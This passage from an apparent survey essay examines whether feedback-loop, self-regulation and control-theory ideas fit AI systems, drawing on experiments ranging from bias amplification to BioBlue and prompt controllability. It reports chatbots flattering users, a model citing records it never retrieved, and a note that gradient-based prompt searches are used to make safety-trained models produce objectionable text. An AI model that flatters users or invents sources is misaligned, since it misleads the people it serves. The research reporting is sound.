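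A stable model isn't necessarily a good one either. At 10 per cent, the bank's average squared error is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If it predicted that nobody would default and charged everyone the lowest rate, 8 per cent of borrowers would default and the error would be 0.08. That prediction looks less accurate, but its error is lower because the lower rate leads to fewer defaults. A bank that only retrains on last year's data won't find this out, because its 10 per cent prediction matches the default rate each year.

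*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field that grew from this paper, repeats that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. The loss of a large neural network does not curve upwards everywhere in the way the theorem requires, so the theorem doesn't cover a language model whose developers retrain it on web pages that include its own earlier output. It doesn't show that such retraining must go wrong, either. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a given model produces the same data whenever somebody puts it to use. Borrowers who remember last year's interest rates, or who have learned how the bank decides, would break that assumption, as the people in Kydland and Prescott's economy did.

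### Where the decision comes back

The bank's interest rate changed whether borrowers repaid, but a decision can feed back into a model in other ways. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on automated decisions and sorts the loops in them by what the decision affects.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
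|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward next time | Non-native speakers stop using a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | The people themselves | Recommended articles shift a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | What the system records about people | A borrower who repays a loan gets a higher credit score |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |
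| Machine-learning model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who received loans |

People can also respond deliberately, which Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial loop. A student who knows a college's admission rule may study harder and become better prepared, or may practise only for the entrance test. The college sees a higher score in both cases, but in the second its rule has changed only the student's record.

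This classification helps identify systems with no loop. Developers may retrain a weather model every night on the day's measurements, which keeps changing its forecasts, but the forecasts don't affect the weather. Pagan and colleagues would call this an open-loop system with memory. A lender's model would also no longer have the loop in the table's last row if the lender somehow learned how every applicant would have repaid, including those it turned down. Writers who call any retraining on new data a "feedback loop" aren't checking whether the model's output affects that data.

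Pagan and colleagues also object to the terms "positive" and "negative". They found a survey that called a loop negative because it made it harder for former prisoners to borrow money, which increased reoffending. An engineer would call that loop positive. They prefer to ask whether a system settles and whether the state it settles in is acceptable, since you can't tell either from the loop's sign.

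They illustrate the point with a simulated platform of 1,000 users in two groups, one of which is less interested in a particular video. When users who don't see the recommendation leave, the less interested group falls from 504 people to 89 over 10,000 steps and then stays near that size. The result is stable but bad for that group. In another version, the system initially underestimates one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As it records what these users click on, the error falls almost to zero, so this loop reduces a bias. The first result depends heavily on the assumption that newcomers join each group in proportion to its current share of the platform's users. The simulations show what such loops can do, but a company would need its own records to find out which of them it has.

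### Biased machines and biased people

Experiments with real people are rarer. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people looked at each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

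The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 judgements. It classified 65 per cent of new sets as "more sad", although only half were, so the bias had grown from 3 points to 15. The noise in people's answers seems to explain this. When the labels were correct except for a 3 per cent bias towards "more sad", the network's bias was also 3 per cent. When the labels were random with the same bias, it classified every set as "more sad", which is the best guess when the pictures don't help predict the labels.

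Finally, new participants judged further sets, saw the network's answer after each of their own, and could then change theirs. They changed it in a third of the cases where the network disagreed. More importantly, their first answers, given before they saw the network's, shifted towards "more sad". They had chosen "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time before the network was introduced. Once it was, the share averaged 56.3 per cent, rising from 50.7 in the first block of trials to 61.4 in the last.

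Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the network and found no such drift. Part of the difference came from the network's stronger bias and part from participants' belief that the answers came from an AI. Participants' share of "more sad" answers rose only to 55.3 per cent when they believed the network was a person, and rose to 54.6 per cent when they believed another person's answers came from an AI.

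This is good evidence for each step, from people to machine and from machine to people, but weaker evidence for a loop, because the experiment ran the sequence only once, with different people at the start and the end. To close the loop, researchers would have to train a second network on the last group's answers and show its output to a third group. The bias grew from about 3 points to about 6 in one pass, which suggests a gain near 2. But the network's share of that gain depended on how noisy the answers were, and the bias can't exceed 50 points, so a second pass might add much less.

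In another of their experiments, people took on less of the machine's bias. Participants estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, alongside an algorithm that overestimated it by 25 points. Their own average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, an increase of about a twelfth of the algorithm's bias. In a follow-up where participants worked only with the biased algorithm, their bias reached 5 points, or a fifth of the algorithm's. An accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15 points to 13.5. The algorithms in these experiments followed fixed rules and learned nothing from the participants, so they influenced people without forming a feedback loop.

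The researchers also asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator in public use, for pictures of a financial manager, and 85 per cent showed white men. After seeing such images, 100 participants became more likely to pick a white man when asked which of six people was probably a financial manager, while participants who saw abstract patterns did not. This could become a loop if people's changed expectations affected the pictures they put online and a later generator trained on those pictures. The full loop would take years, and the experiment tested only the first part, the effect of generated images on people's expectations.

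### Chatbots and delusions

In 2025 and 2026 journalists and clinicians described people whose delusions had deepened over long conversations with chatbots, and many attributed this to a feedback loop. In the proposed loop, which runs within one conversation, the user states a belief, the chatbot agrees, the user becomes surer and says so, and the chatbot agrees more strongly. Watters compares this to a howling loudspeaker, which requires a gain of at least 1, but notes that some researchers use "neural howlround" to mean a model getting stuck in its own interpretation while it generates text. This second loop doesn't need a user, and a user's delusion isn't evidence of it.

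Researchers have measured parts of the loop with users. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review of chatbots and mental health, summarises a 2026 *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues. They found that sycophantic answers, which flatter users or agree with them too readily, are common across leading models. These answers made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel, and increased their trust in the chatbot and dependence on it.

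These findings concern quarrels and trust, not delusions, and they cover only the chatbot's effect on the user. The claim of a runaway loop also requires measuring how much more the chatbot agrees when the user sounds more certain. Suppose a one-point rise in the user's conviction, on a ten-point scale, makes the chatbot's agreement half a point stronger, and each point of agreement adds 0.6 of a point to the conviction. The gain is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so an initial rise of one point levels off at about 1.4 points, though that could still harm somebody who is already ill.

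An experimenter could test the return path without putting vulnerable people at risk by using harmless false beliefs. One group would talk to an ordinary chatbot. In the other, software would tone down expressions of certainty in users' messages before they reached the chatbot. If conviction rose equally in both groups, the chatbot's agreement would matter but the loop would not. Case reports can't separate these explanations, because people whose conviction is growing for other reasons may also spend more time with a chatbot and tell it more.

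### AI that speeds up AI research

The strength of a feedback loop matters most in the claim that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define a feedback loop as a system's outputs today becoming its inputs tomorrow. They note that most technologies arguably have one (better computers help engineers design better computers, for example), so they ask how strong the loop is.

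In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, researchers improve algorithmic efficiency, so that reaching a given level of ability takes less computing. Higher efficiency produces more capable AI, which helps to find further improvements. The AI system itself, or a successor, returns to the teams that build the next one, probably after some months. Cunningham and colleagues describe each step by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. They multiply the elasticities along a loop to get its strength.

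With human labour, computing power and other outside inputs held constant, efficiency growth speeds up only if a 1 per cent rise in efficiency increases the flow of new improvements by more than 1 per cent, counting every path between them. If the flow increases by 0.5 per cent, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent. If it increases by 1.5 per cent, each doubling raises the growth rate by 41 per cent. The threshold of 1 therefore means something different here than it does for the microphone, where a howl dies away below it. AI below the threshold keeps improving, but at a falling rate unless people add more researchers or chips.

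To compare this condition with data, the economists rearrange it into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

- The return to research is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so they put it at 1.
- A tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on many tests of AI models. This corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5.
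- The remaining factor is the increase in research productivity from one more point on the index. It has to be at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

From engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, they estimate that the last figure has been about 9 per cent a point since coding agents appeared, which makes the product about 0.6. For the loop to sustain itself, tripling efficiency would have to triple research productivity, but at this rate it only about doubles it. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but that the loop appears to be getting stronger.

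The estimate is rough, as they say, and small changes in it can reverse the conclusion. They also list an estimate that efficiency has grown tenfold a year, counting every stage of building a model. With research effort still tripling, that lowers the threshold from 15 per cent to 7 under the same formula, which is below the estimated 9. If research effort has instead grown fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the threshold rises to 23 per cent. Faster growth in effort is plausible, because OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold in six months. No laboratory publishes what it spends on this. The 9 per cent is also based partly on people's own impressions of their productivity, which ranged from 1.4 to 2 times normal in one survey and reached about 4 times at one laboratory.

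Even a strong feedback loop could eventually stop producing gains. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double the program's speed on that chip. Research may also have to wait for experiments that need scarce chips, or for judgements that only people can make. In this model, machines able to design better machines need not cause an intelligence explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that such machines would "unquestionably" cause one. AI might also become much better at tuning algorithms but not at other work, in which case the acceleration would hardly show in the wider economy.

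### What the phrase has to specify

To explain something as a feedback loop, a writer has to name the output that returns, the path it takes, the delay and the thing it changes. To explain runaway growth or steadiness, the writer also has to give the direction and strength of the effect. There should also be some reason to think the result would have been different without that path.

Suppose a developer says that a feedback loop has made a chatbot flatter its users. Raters may have preferred flattering answers, in which case the loop changed the model's weights during training and the developer has to change the ratings or the reward model. The chatbot may instead be picking up each user's opinions during a conversation, and starting a new one would remove the flattery. Or users who dislike flattery may have left, so that the ratings now come from people who enjoy it, and the developer needs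 to hear from those who left. The model may also have learned to flatter from books and web pages written before it existed, in which case there was no loop, because nothing the model did came back to it.

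## Whether AI systems regulate themselves

A feedback loop can amplify changes instead of holding something steady, as it does when a microphone howls, so finding one in an AI system doesn't show that the system regulates anything. People who call a model self-regulating may mean that it can hold an outside variable at a target somebody has given it, that it restores its own internal state or output after a disturbance, or that it has standards of its own to maintain, as a living body does. These claims need different evidence. For example, a household thermostat can hold a room at 20°C, but it can't repair itself if somebody cuts a wire, and it doesn't choose its own target temperature.

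### Two levels to keep near 100

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, a study they revised in February 2026, tested whether language models can hold an outside variable at a target. They used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and a text simulation of an agent whose body has an internal level to keep near a target. At each step the model reads the level and the latest rewards, and replies with the number of potatoes to eat, which can be zero but not negative. The level then changes:

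new level = old level + amount eaten + random change

The random changes average about −1 per step, so the level of an agent that never ate would fall by about 100 units over a 100-step trial. The model can't predict these changes, so it has to respond to the level. Deviations of up to 10 carry no penalty. Beyond that, each unit of deviation subtracts 10 points per step, while each potato eaten adds one.

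In 10 trials each, both models largely kept the level near its target. This is regulation by feedback, and it is evidence that a system trained to predict text can regulate something.

Problems began when Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave the models two levels, A and B, each with a target of 100 and its own random changes. Eating for one level did not affect the other, so a model only had to do the same simple task twice. Some trials went well to the end, but in others the model performed well for tens of steps and then drove one level far above its target.

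The most extreme printed run, by GPT-4o mini, ended with B 10,978 above its target. For some of the steps, the table shows the distance from the target just before the model replied.

| Step | Reading of A | Reading of B | Added to A | Added to B | Did the reply oppose B's deviation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | Yes, by exactly the shortfall |
| 5 | −4 | −5 | 4 | 0 | No, B was low and got nothing |
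| 6 | +4 | −3 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| 7 | +5 | +5 | 0 | 0 | Yes, by waiting |
| 8 | +4 | +3 | 0 | 5 | No, it enlarged the deviation |
| 9 | −2 | +5 | 2 | 0 | Yes, by waiting |
| 10 | +1 | +10 | 0 | 10 | No |
| 31 | +4 | +301 | 0 | 15 | No |
| 45 | +1 | +871 | 0 | 80 | No |
| 46 | −2 | +955 | 5 | 0 | Yes, by waiting |
| 47 | +5 | +948 | 0 | 85 | No |
| 99 | 0 | +10,657 | 0 | 325 | No |
| 100 | −6 | +10,984 | 6 | 0 | Yes, by waiting |

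The model's replies can't lower a level, so when B is too high the model should add nothing and let B fall by about 1 a step. A missing minus sign doesn't explain the run. It could explain step 10, when B was 10 too high and the model added 10, which would have been correct for a shortfall of 10. But two steps later B was 25 too high and the model added 5.

In all 25 of the printed steps from the eighth onwards, the model fed A if A was below its target and fed B otherwise, so A stayed between 6 below its target and 10 above it. B's own reading had no visible effect on whether the model fed B, and from step 31 it had no visible effect on the amount either. The amounts rose by 5 each time: 15, 20, 25, 30, 35. At step 46, after giving B 80, the model fed A because A was below its target, then resumed feeding B with 85. The multiples of 5 from 15 to 325 add up to 10,710, which is within 30 units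 of B's rise from 301 to 10,984.

In control terms, the model ran a closed loop for A and an open loop for B, although it received readings of both. Wang and colleagues' term "feedback blindness" fits its handling of B exactly. The rewards didn't help, even though the prompt after step 99 reported that the model's reply had earned 325 points for eating and lost 109,840 for the excess.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that such failures resemble a runaway optimiser, a system that pushes one quantity up without limit. They also suggest that a model may simply continue the pattern of its own earlier replies. That explanation fits this run better, because the supply of food was unlimited and a maximiser could have added a million at once instead of going up in fives. In another of their simulations, of harvesting a crop that regrows, GPT-4o mini kept harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation while the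 crop was at its maximum.

The evidence comes from two models, both from 2024. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose the printed runs to illustrate failures and give no totals, so readers can't tell how often a level went out of control. One of these runs may not show a failure. In it, Claude 3.5 Haiku used only the amounts 0 and 7, but many thermostats also have just two settings, and in the printed steps the model never fed a level that was above its target.

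### A language model in place of the thermostat

Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (July 2026) reported an experiment very close to the heated room. Five language models used a heater and a fan to control the temperature of a box about half a metre wide. Every minute for about six hours, the model received the temperatures inside and outside the box and a set point that changed over time. It returned a heater power between 0 and 1, a fan setting of on or off, and an explanation.

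Qwen-3 (14 billion weights) missed the set point by 0.09°C on average. GPT-4o and Mistral (7 billion weights) stayed within 1°C on average, though Mistral lagged behind the set point by 15 to 20 minutes. The two smallest models, Gemma-3 and Phi-4 Mini, left the box several degrees too cold, with the fan running and the heater barely on.

The prompt described a proportional controller in words. It specified that the heater raises the temperature and the fan lowers it, defined the error as the temperature minus the set point, and called for smaller control values when the error was small. Following someone else's rule still counts as regulation, since that is all a thermostat does. But the smallest models could not reliably follow the rule, and their output sometimes included the claim that the fan would warm the box.

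An overlapping team had already tried GPT-4o on a real greenhouse of the same size, with a live plant inside. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, gave the model the target and current temperatures and asked for heater and fan settings. The prompt didn't say how each device affects the temperature, so the model had to supply that itself, presumably from its training. It followed the changing target reasonably well. In a version with access to past records, one search failed, and the model recommended 75 per cent heat with the fan on, citing "historical data" that it had never retrieved.

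The models differed more when they were given conflicting demands. When Østensen and colleagues put minimising heater use ahead of accuracy, Mistral nearly stopped heating and its average error rose to 6.5°C, while Qwen-3's error barely changed. But minimising heater use isn't the same as holding a second variable at its own target, so these experiments confirm that a model can hold one variable but don't show whether better models than BioBlue's can hold two.

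Tests of newer models over long tasks mostly measure something other than self-regulation. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models each run a simulated company for a year, starting with $200,000. Only three consistently finished with more than they began with, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging $1.27 million. More money always means a better score, so a model that drives one number up without limit would score high here and terribly in BioBlue.

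### Repair inside the network

So far the variable has been outside the model, but researchers have found that a network can also partly make up for damage to itself. Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running total, a long list of numbers that the last step turns into a score for every possible next token. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that when one attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, was removed, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to teach it to develop backups.

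Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads, the parts that make up an attention layer. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token. If replacing the head's output with an unrelated one lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3.

This kind of compensation appeared in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the network overcorrected, raising the correct token's score above its level before the damage.

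Part of the repair involves no response to the damage at all. Before the last step, the network divides its running total by a measure of the total's size, an operation called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. In the same way, when a firm leaves a market, the other firms' shares rise even if their sales don't. If r is the old divisor over the new one, then

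change in score = (r − 1) × old score − r × head's contribution

If the old score is 10, the contribution is 0.5 and r is 1.02, the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. As with the marble in the bowl, part of the loss is offset without any mechanism that detects and corrects it. Rushing and Nanda think this effect may account for about 30 per cent of the repair they measured.

The rest comes from later parts of the network that change their output when an earlier part is missing. No part of the network is known to store what the missing head would have contributed and compare it with what arrived, so the network has no obvious set point or error signal. It also has no feedback loop while it computes a single token, because a later layer can't send its result back to an earlier one. Engineers would call this arrangement feedforward. "Compensation" describes it better than "self-repair", since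 the damaged head stays damaged.

Layers also counteract each other in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the running total, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. In five of seven model families, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally large, this means the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first one added.

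This behaviour develops during training. In one model, OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5 per cent of training and had begun to appear by 21 per cent. When Patrawala and colleagues altered one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted the strength of its opposing output to match. That is closer to regulation than anything in the damage experiments, because the response depends on the size of what it opposes. They interpret this as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones. But a layer that always removes part of what the previous layer added isn't necessarily correcting an error. To show that it is, somebody would have to establish what the total should be and that the removal brings the total closer to it.

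### Recovering from a push

Activation steering allows a more direct test because experimenters can keep pushing a model off its subject while it answers. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain things, such as how to calculate a probability, while adding an unrelated topic to their internal state at every token. Another model divided each answer into attempts wherever the text openly started again, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. The experimenters set the steering strength so that first attempts scored about 30 on average.

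In one case, Llama-3.3-70B answered the probability question with remarks about standing, sitting and lying down. It then stopped, said it had made a mistake and gave a proper explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75. The steering was still active during the second attempt, which included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

Recoveries like this were rare. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4 per cent of its steered answers and improved in 3.8 per cent, and four smaller models improved in fewer than 1 per cent. None of 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart, so steering caused the restarts. The method counts only open restarts, so it would miss an answer that returned to the subject without one.

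McKenzie and colleagues then investigated what triggers a restart. They gave the off-topic openings to the same model with steering switched off, as if it had just written them. The model restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent under steering, and about 95 per cent of those restarts succeeded, compared with about half under steering. The off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a correction. This is feedback in the engineering sense, with the user's question serving as the set point.

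The error signal is harder to find. The team identified 26 features of the model's internal state that distinguish answers that match their question from answers that don't. In answers with a restart, these features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in answers without one. Holding all 26 at zero cut the rate of restarts by a quarter, to 5.5 per cent, whereas removing random features that were just as active did not reduce it. The features therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts still happen without them.

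Staying on the subject afterwards is a separate matter, because the push continues. In 447 cases the experimenters compared how well the steered model carried on from different starting texts:

- With no starting text, the continuation scored 8.7.
- After an on-topic passage that the model had written without steering, it scored 30.4.
- After the model's own correction, it scored 54.5.

Recent on-topic words therefore explain about half of the improvement. The other half may come from the correction's wording, since text that includes an admission of going off topic may be a stronger cue than text that stayed on topic throughout. Or the model may be using some trace of the push itself, which would be a more interesting kind of regulation.

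Prompting and training can both make restarts more common. When the prompt told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, the share of answers with a restart rose from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on invented examples of self-correction. It restarted more often, but its restarts were no more successful than before. McDermott's warning about names applies here, since the training taught the model to produce the words of a correction without making it better at correcting.

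### Can a model steer itself?

A stronger claim is that models can change their own activations on purpose. Experiments testing this borrow from neurofeedback, in which a person watches a display driven by their own brain activity and learns to change that activity. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) showed models a series of sentences, each with a label computed from the model's activations, and then asked for a new sentence with a given label. The activations moved in the requested direction. The paper concludes that models can monitor and control some of their internal states, within limits.

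Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) point out a simpler explanation in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. If the sentences labelled 1 are all about kindness, the model can write another kind sentence, which will produce the activations that go with kind sentences. Anybody reading the examples could write such a sentence without access to the model's activations. Ji-An's team had also run a version in which the experimenters fixed the sentence. Even then, the model could pick up the pattern from the examples, and its activations might reflect the sentence it was about to write before the experimenters replaced it.

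Aoki and colleagues ran a test without the clue. Their models had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, they received a score from 0 to 100 and were told only to make it as high as possible. The score came from a probe, a small program that uses the model's activations to estimate a property such as whether the sentence is positive or negative. Some runs rewarded a positive reading, some a negative one, and some gave random scores.

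At the middle layer, with sentences from film reviews, the positivity reading rose over the 50 turns whichever direction the experimenters rewarded, and even when the scores were random. An experiment that only rewarded positivity would therefore have appeared to show the model learning to control its internal state.

Across four models, three sets of sentences and five depths in the network, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. That is more than chance should produce, but every effect was small, less than half of the ordinary spread between sentences. Qwen3-8B had 19 significant results out of 30, while the larger Qwen3-32B had only 6. Aoki and colleagues add that a model could have the ability and still fail this test, and that other models might do better.

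Even a clear success would not have shown regulation, because a model that pushes its score as high as it can has no set point, just as RLHF has none.

### Standards of its own

In all these experiments a person supplied the target, the question or the score. Some writers think a system has standards of its own only if things can go well or badly for it, and that this requires a body. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio ask whose goals an intelligent machine pursues, and propose robots with soft, easily damaged bodies full of sensors. These robots would have to keep their own condition within narrow limits to go on working. Their sensor readings would show whether things were going well or badly for them, and Man and Damasio think such readings could become the robots' equivalent of feelings.

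The neuroscientist Anil Seth goes further, arguing in work published in 2025 that feeling probably depends on being alive. On his account, the brain constantly makes predictions about the heart, gut and blood to keep the organism alive, and emotions and moods grow out of those predictions. This regulation extends down to single cells, which have to keep rebuilding themselves. A computer could simulate every step of this without becoming any more alive.

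BioBlue's prompt uses the word "interoception" for the level, which is the physiologist's term for sensing the inside of one's own body, but nothing happened to GPT-4o mini when B went 10,978 above its target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose treat the body as part of the model's surroundings and say that the readings could come from someone else's body, such as a human patient's.

Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on what the parts of a system do, whatever they are made of. They can ask Seth which feature of a living body is needed for feeling. If it is the regulation of vital variables, engineers can build that, as Man and Damasio suggest. If it is metabolism, Seth has to explain why feeling should depend on cells replacing their material when another material could take over the same role. A patient in intensive care can still feel pain while machines breathe for her, clean her blood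 and control her temperature, so feeling doesn't require the body to do all of its own regulating.

Seth can answer that her cells are still alive. He can also accept that a patient under general anaesthetic feels nothing while the body goes on regulating its blood sugar, because he claims only that life is necessary for feeling. The dispute is hard to settle from known cases, since everyone who has ever reported a feeling was both alive and organised in the way functionalists care about.

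A system can have a standard of its own without feeling anything, though. A plant closes the pores in its leaves when it is short of water, and it would be harmed if it failed to, but few people would say that it feels thirsty. On Seth's view, finding a standard inside an AI system would therefore not show that the system feels anything. On a functionalist view, whether it showed this would depend on what else the system does.

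### Which words fit, and how to find out

"Regulation" is the right word for a model that holds a temperature or a level at a given target. "Self-regulation" is wrong unless the prompt counts as part of the system, because the prompt's writer set the target. We don't yet know whether current models can hold several levels at once, but BioBlue's published code could help answer that. An experimenter would report every trial and, in half of them, show the model only the present readings, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose say are enough for the task. If levels grow out of control only when the model can see its earlier replies, it is copying those replies, and shortening the history should help.

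Recovery from steering best fits the term "self-regulation". The user sets the topic, but in the basic experiment nobody told the model to return to it, so that tendency must come from its training. The experiment lacks a version of the cardboard strip in Powers's test for a controlled variable. The experimenter would keep steering the model but replace the off-topic words in the context with on-topic ones as they appeared. If the restarts stopped, the model had been sensing its own text, but if they continued, it must have some more direct way to detect the steering.

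To test whether a model regulates its activations, the experimenter could ask it to hold its score at 60 instead of raising it. While the model repeats its fixed sentence, the experimenter would use steering to push the score up or down at random. A model that regulates its activations would offset these pushes, but not if it received random scores instead of its own.

An experimenter could test whether a model has its own standard for, say, tone by removing every instruction about tone, pushing the replies towards rudeness and measuring how far they return. If they return to the same tone without instructions, the standard is in the weights. The experimenter could then add instructions asking for rudeness, from mild to insistent, and see how strong they have to be before the replies settle at a different tone.

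"Homeostasis" in Cannon's sense does not yet fit any of these systems, because none is known to come to harm when its regulation fails. A robot like Man and Damasio's could be harmed in this way, but Seth and a functionalist could agree on every movement it would make and still disagree about whether it felt anything.

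## Whether control theory's measures and guarantees carry over

Control theory lets engineers calculate which room temperatures a thermostat can reach, how much error it will leave and when it will start to oscillate. Researchers have tried to do the same for language models. Some borrowed only a term from control theory, while others borrowed a measure, a controller design or a proof. A proof gives the strongest guarantee, but the guarantee applies to a model only if the model satisfies the proof's assumptions.

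### Reaching one token

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) gave an early precise definition of controlling a model by prompting. The starting state is a passage of text, the control input is a short prompt placed before it, and the output is the model's next token. The model always outputs the most probable token, so the same prompt and passage always give the same result. A token is reachable from a passage if some prompt makes the model produce it.

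Under the strict definition, a model is controllable only if every possible text is reachable from every possible starting text. Nobody can test that, because there are infinitely many texts, so a second measure, k-ε controllability, uses a list of passages. An experimenter pairs each passage with a target output. The model is k-ε controllable on that list if prompts of at most k tokens reach the target in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the pairs.

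The experiments tested Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b on passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Prompts of at most 10 tokens could make the model choose the token that really came next at least 97 per cent of the time. They could make it choose the 75 tokens it had rated most likely at least 85 per cent of the time. Some of the tokens it had rated least likely became its first choice after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

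A search algorithm found these prompts. It calculates how swapping each token of the prompt would change the output, tries the promising swaps and repeats. A successful prompt proves that the target is reachable, but the search can miss prompts that work, so the true percentages may be higher. The search needs access to the model's internal calculations, and its prompts don't have to make sense, so the results don't show what a person typing ordinary requests could achieve. They matter more for security, since other researchers have used the same kind of search to make safety-trained models produce objectionable text.

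Bhargava and colleagues also prove a theorem, but it covers only a single attention head, whereas a language model combines many heads with other components. The theorem gives a condition, calculated from the head's weights, that every reachable output must meet. The figure of 97 per cent comes from the searches, not from the theorem. Bhargava and colleagues therefore apply definitions and a measure from control theory to whole models, but they don't prove a guarantee for them.

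### Reaching every value from every start

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) set a harder test and found that current generative models are rarely controllable, even on simple tasks. The output is a measured property of a whole reply, such as a formality score between 0 and 1, and the control inputs are ordinary requests. The researchers send many requests after one conversation opening to estimate which values can be reached from it. They repeat this with other openings and keep only the values reached from all of them.

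The definition allows failure from a chosen fraction of starting points. In one of the paper's examples, a conversation can open in four ways and the user asks for a sentence of some length from 1 to 10. If lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 can each be reached from three of the four openings, the model counts as controllable on those lengths when failure from a quarter of the openings is allowed. The experiments allowed failure from a tenth.

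The main task was to get the model to write a story of a given formality within five turns. After each story, a standard message gave the model the requested score, the actual score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. The table gives the results for this task and several others.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Formality, no worked examples | None of three small language models covered the whole range |
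| Formality, five worked examples | Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it; SmolLM3-3B did not |
| Even or odd whole numbers; text of a given length | Gemma3-4B followed requests almost perfectly |
| Pictures with 0 to 20 objects | The best image model, FLUX-s, typically missed by about 3.5 objects |
| Pictures with an object in a given position | Worse than counting |
| Pictures with a given colour saturation | Not controllable |

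These findings are compatible with the 97 per cent figure, partly because reaching one output from one start is much easier than reaching every output from every start. Suppose a user can reach each of ten values from 97 per cent of openings, with failures scattered at random. The chance that a given value is reachable from all of 50 openings is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent, so only about two of the ten values would pass a test that allowed no failures.

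Bhargava's team searched for any string of tokens that worked, whereas Cheng and colleagues sampled requests from a fixed template. Cheng's team checked by hand that some input could produce the formality scores they asked for, including 0 and 1. So when the models failed, the outputs were possible, but the usual way of asking didn't produce them.

A fully controllable model may still not produce what is requested. If requests for a formality of 0.3 always produced 0.7, and requests for 0.7 always produced 0.3, both values would be reachable but neither request would be met. So the team also measured how far results fell from requests. Qwen3-4B's typical error was 0.09 after five worked examples. Without examples, larger Qwen models covered more of the range, but the largest, with 14 billion weights, still missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for scores picked at random. The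 tests don't cover today's largest models, which may do better.

The formality task is also one of the few real feedback loops in this research. The model received its error as a number, as a thermostat does, but it often overshot the target instead of closing in on it. An experimenter could look for a loop gain by plotting each change in score against the preceding error. If the points lay close to a line, the heated-room calculation would apply.

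Cheng and colleagues do have a proof that holds for actual models. To find every value that turns up in at least a share p of the results, with a chance of failure of at most δ, an experimenter needs at least

log(δ / N) / log(1 − p)

samples, where N is the number of intervals into which the scale is divided (and never fewer than N samples). With ten intervals and p and δ both at 5 per cent, 104 samples are enough. The proof assumes a finite number of intervals and independent samples, and the experimenter can make sure of both. It doesn't matter how the model works, because the proof comes from statistics and would apply equally well to a vending machine. Control theory supplied the question.

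As the team says, the guarantee doesn't transfer to other requests, openings or scorers. It also doesn't cover results rarer than p. If the two possible results are "safe" and "unsafe", finding an unsafe reply that turns up once in 10,000 requests takes about 37,000 samples at the same confidence. Even that many samples wouldn't protect against an attacker, who doesn't choose requests at random.

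### Steering as proportional control

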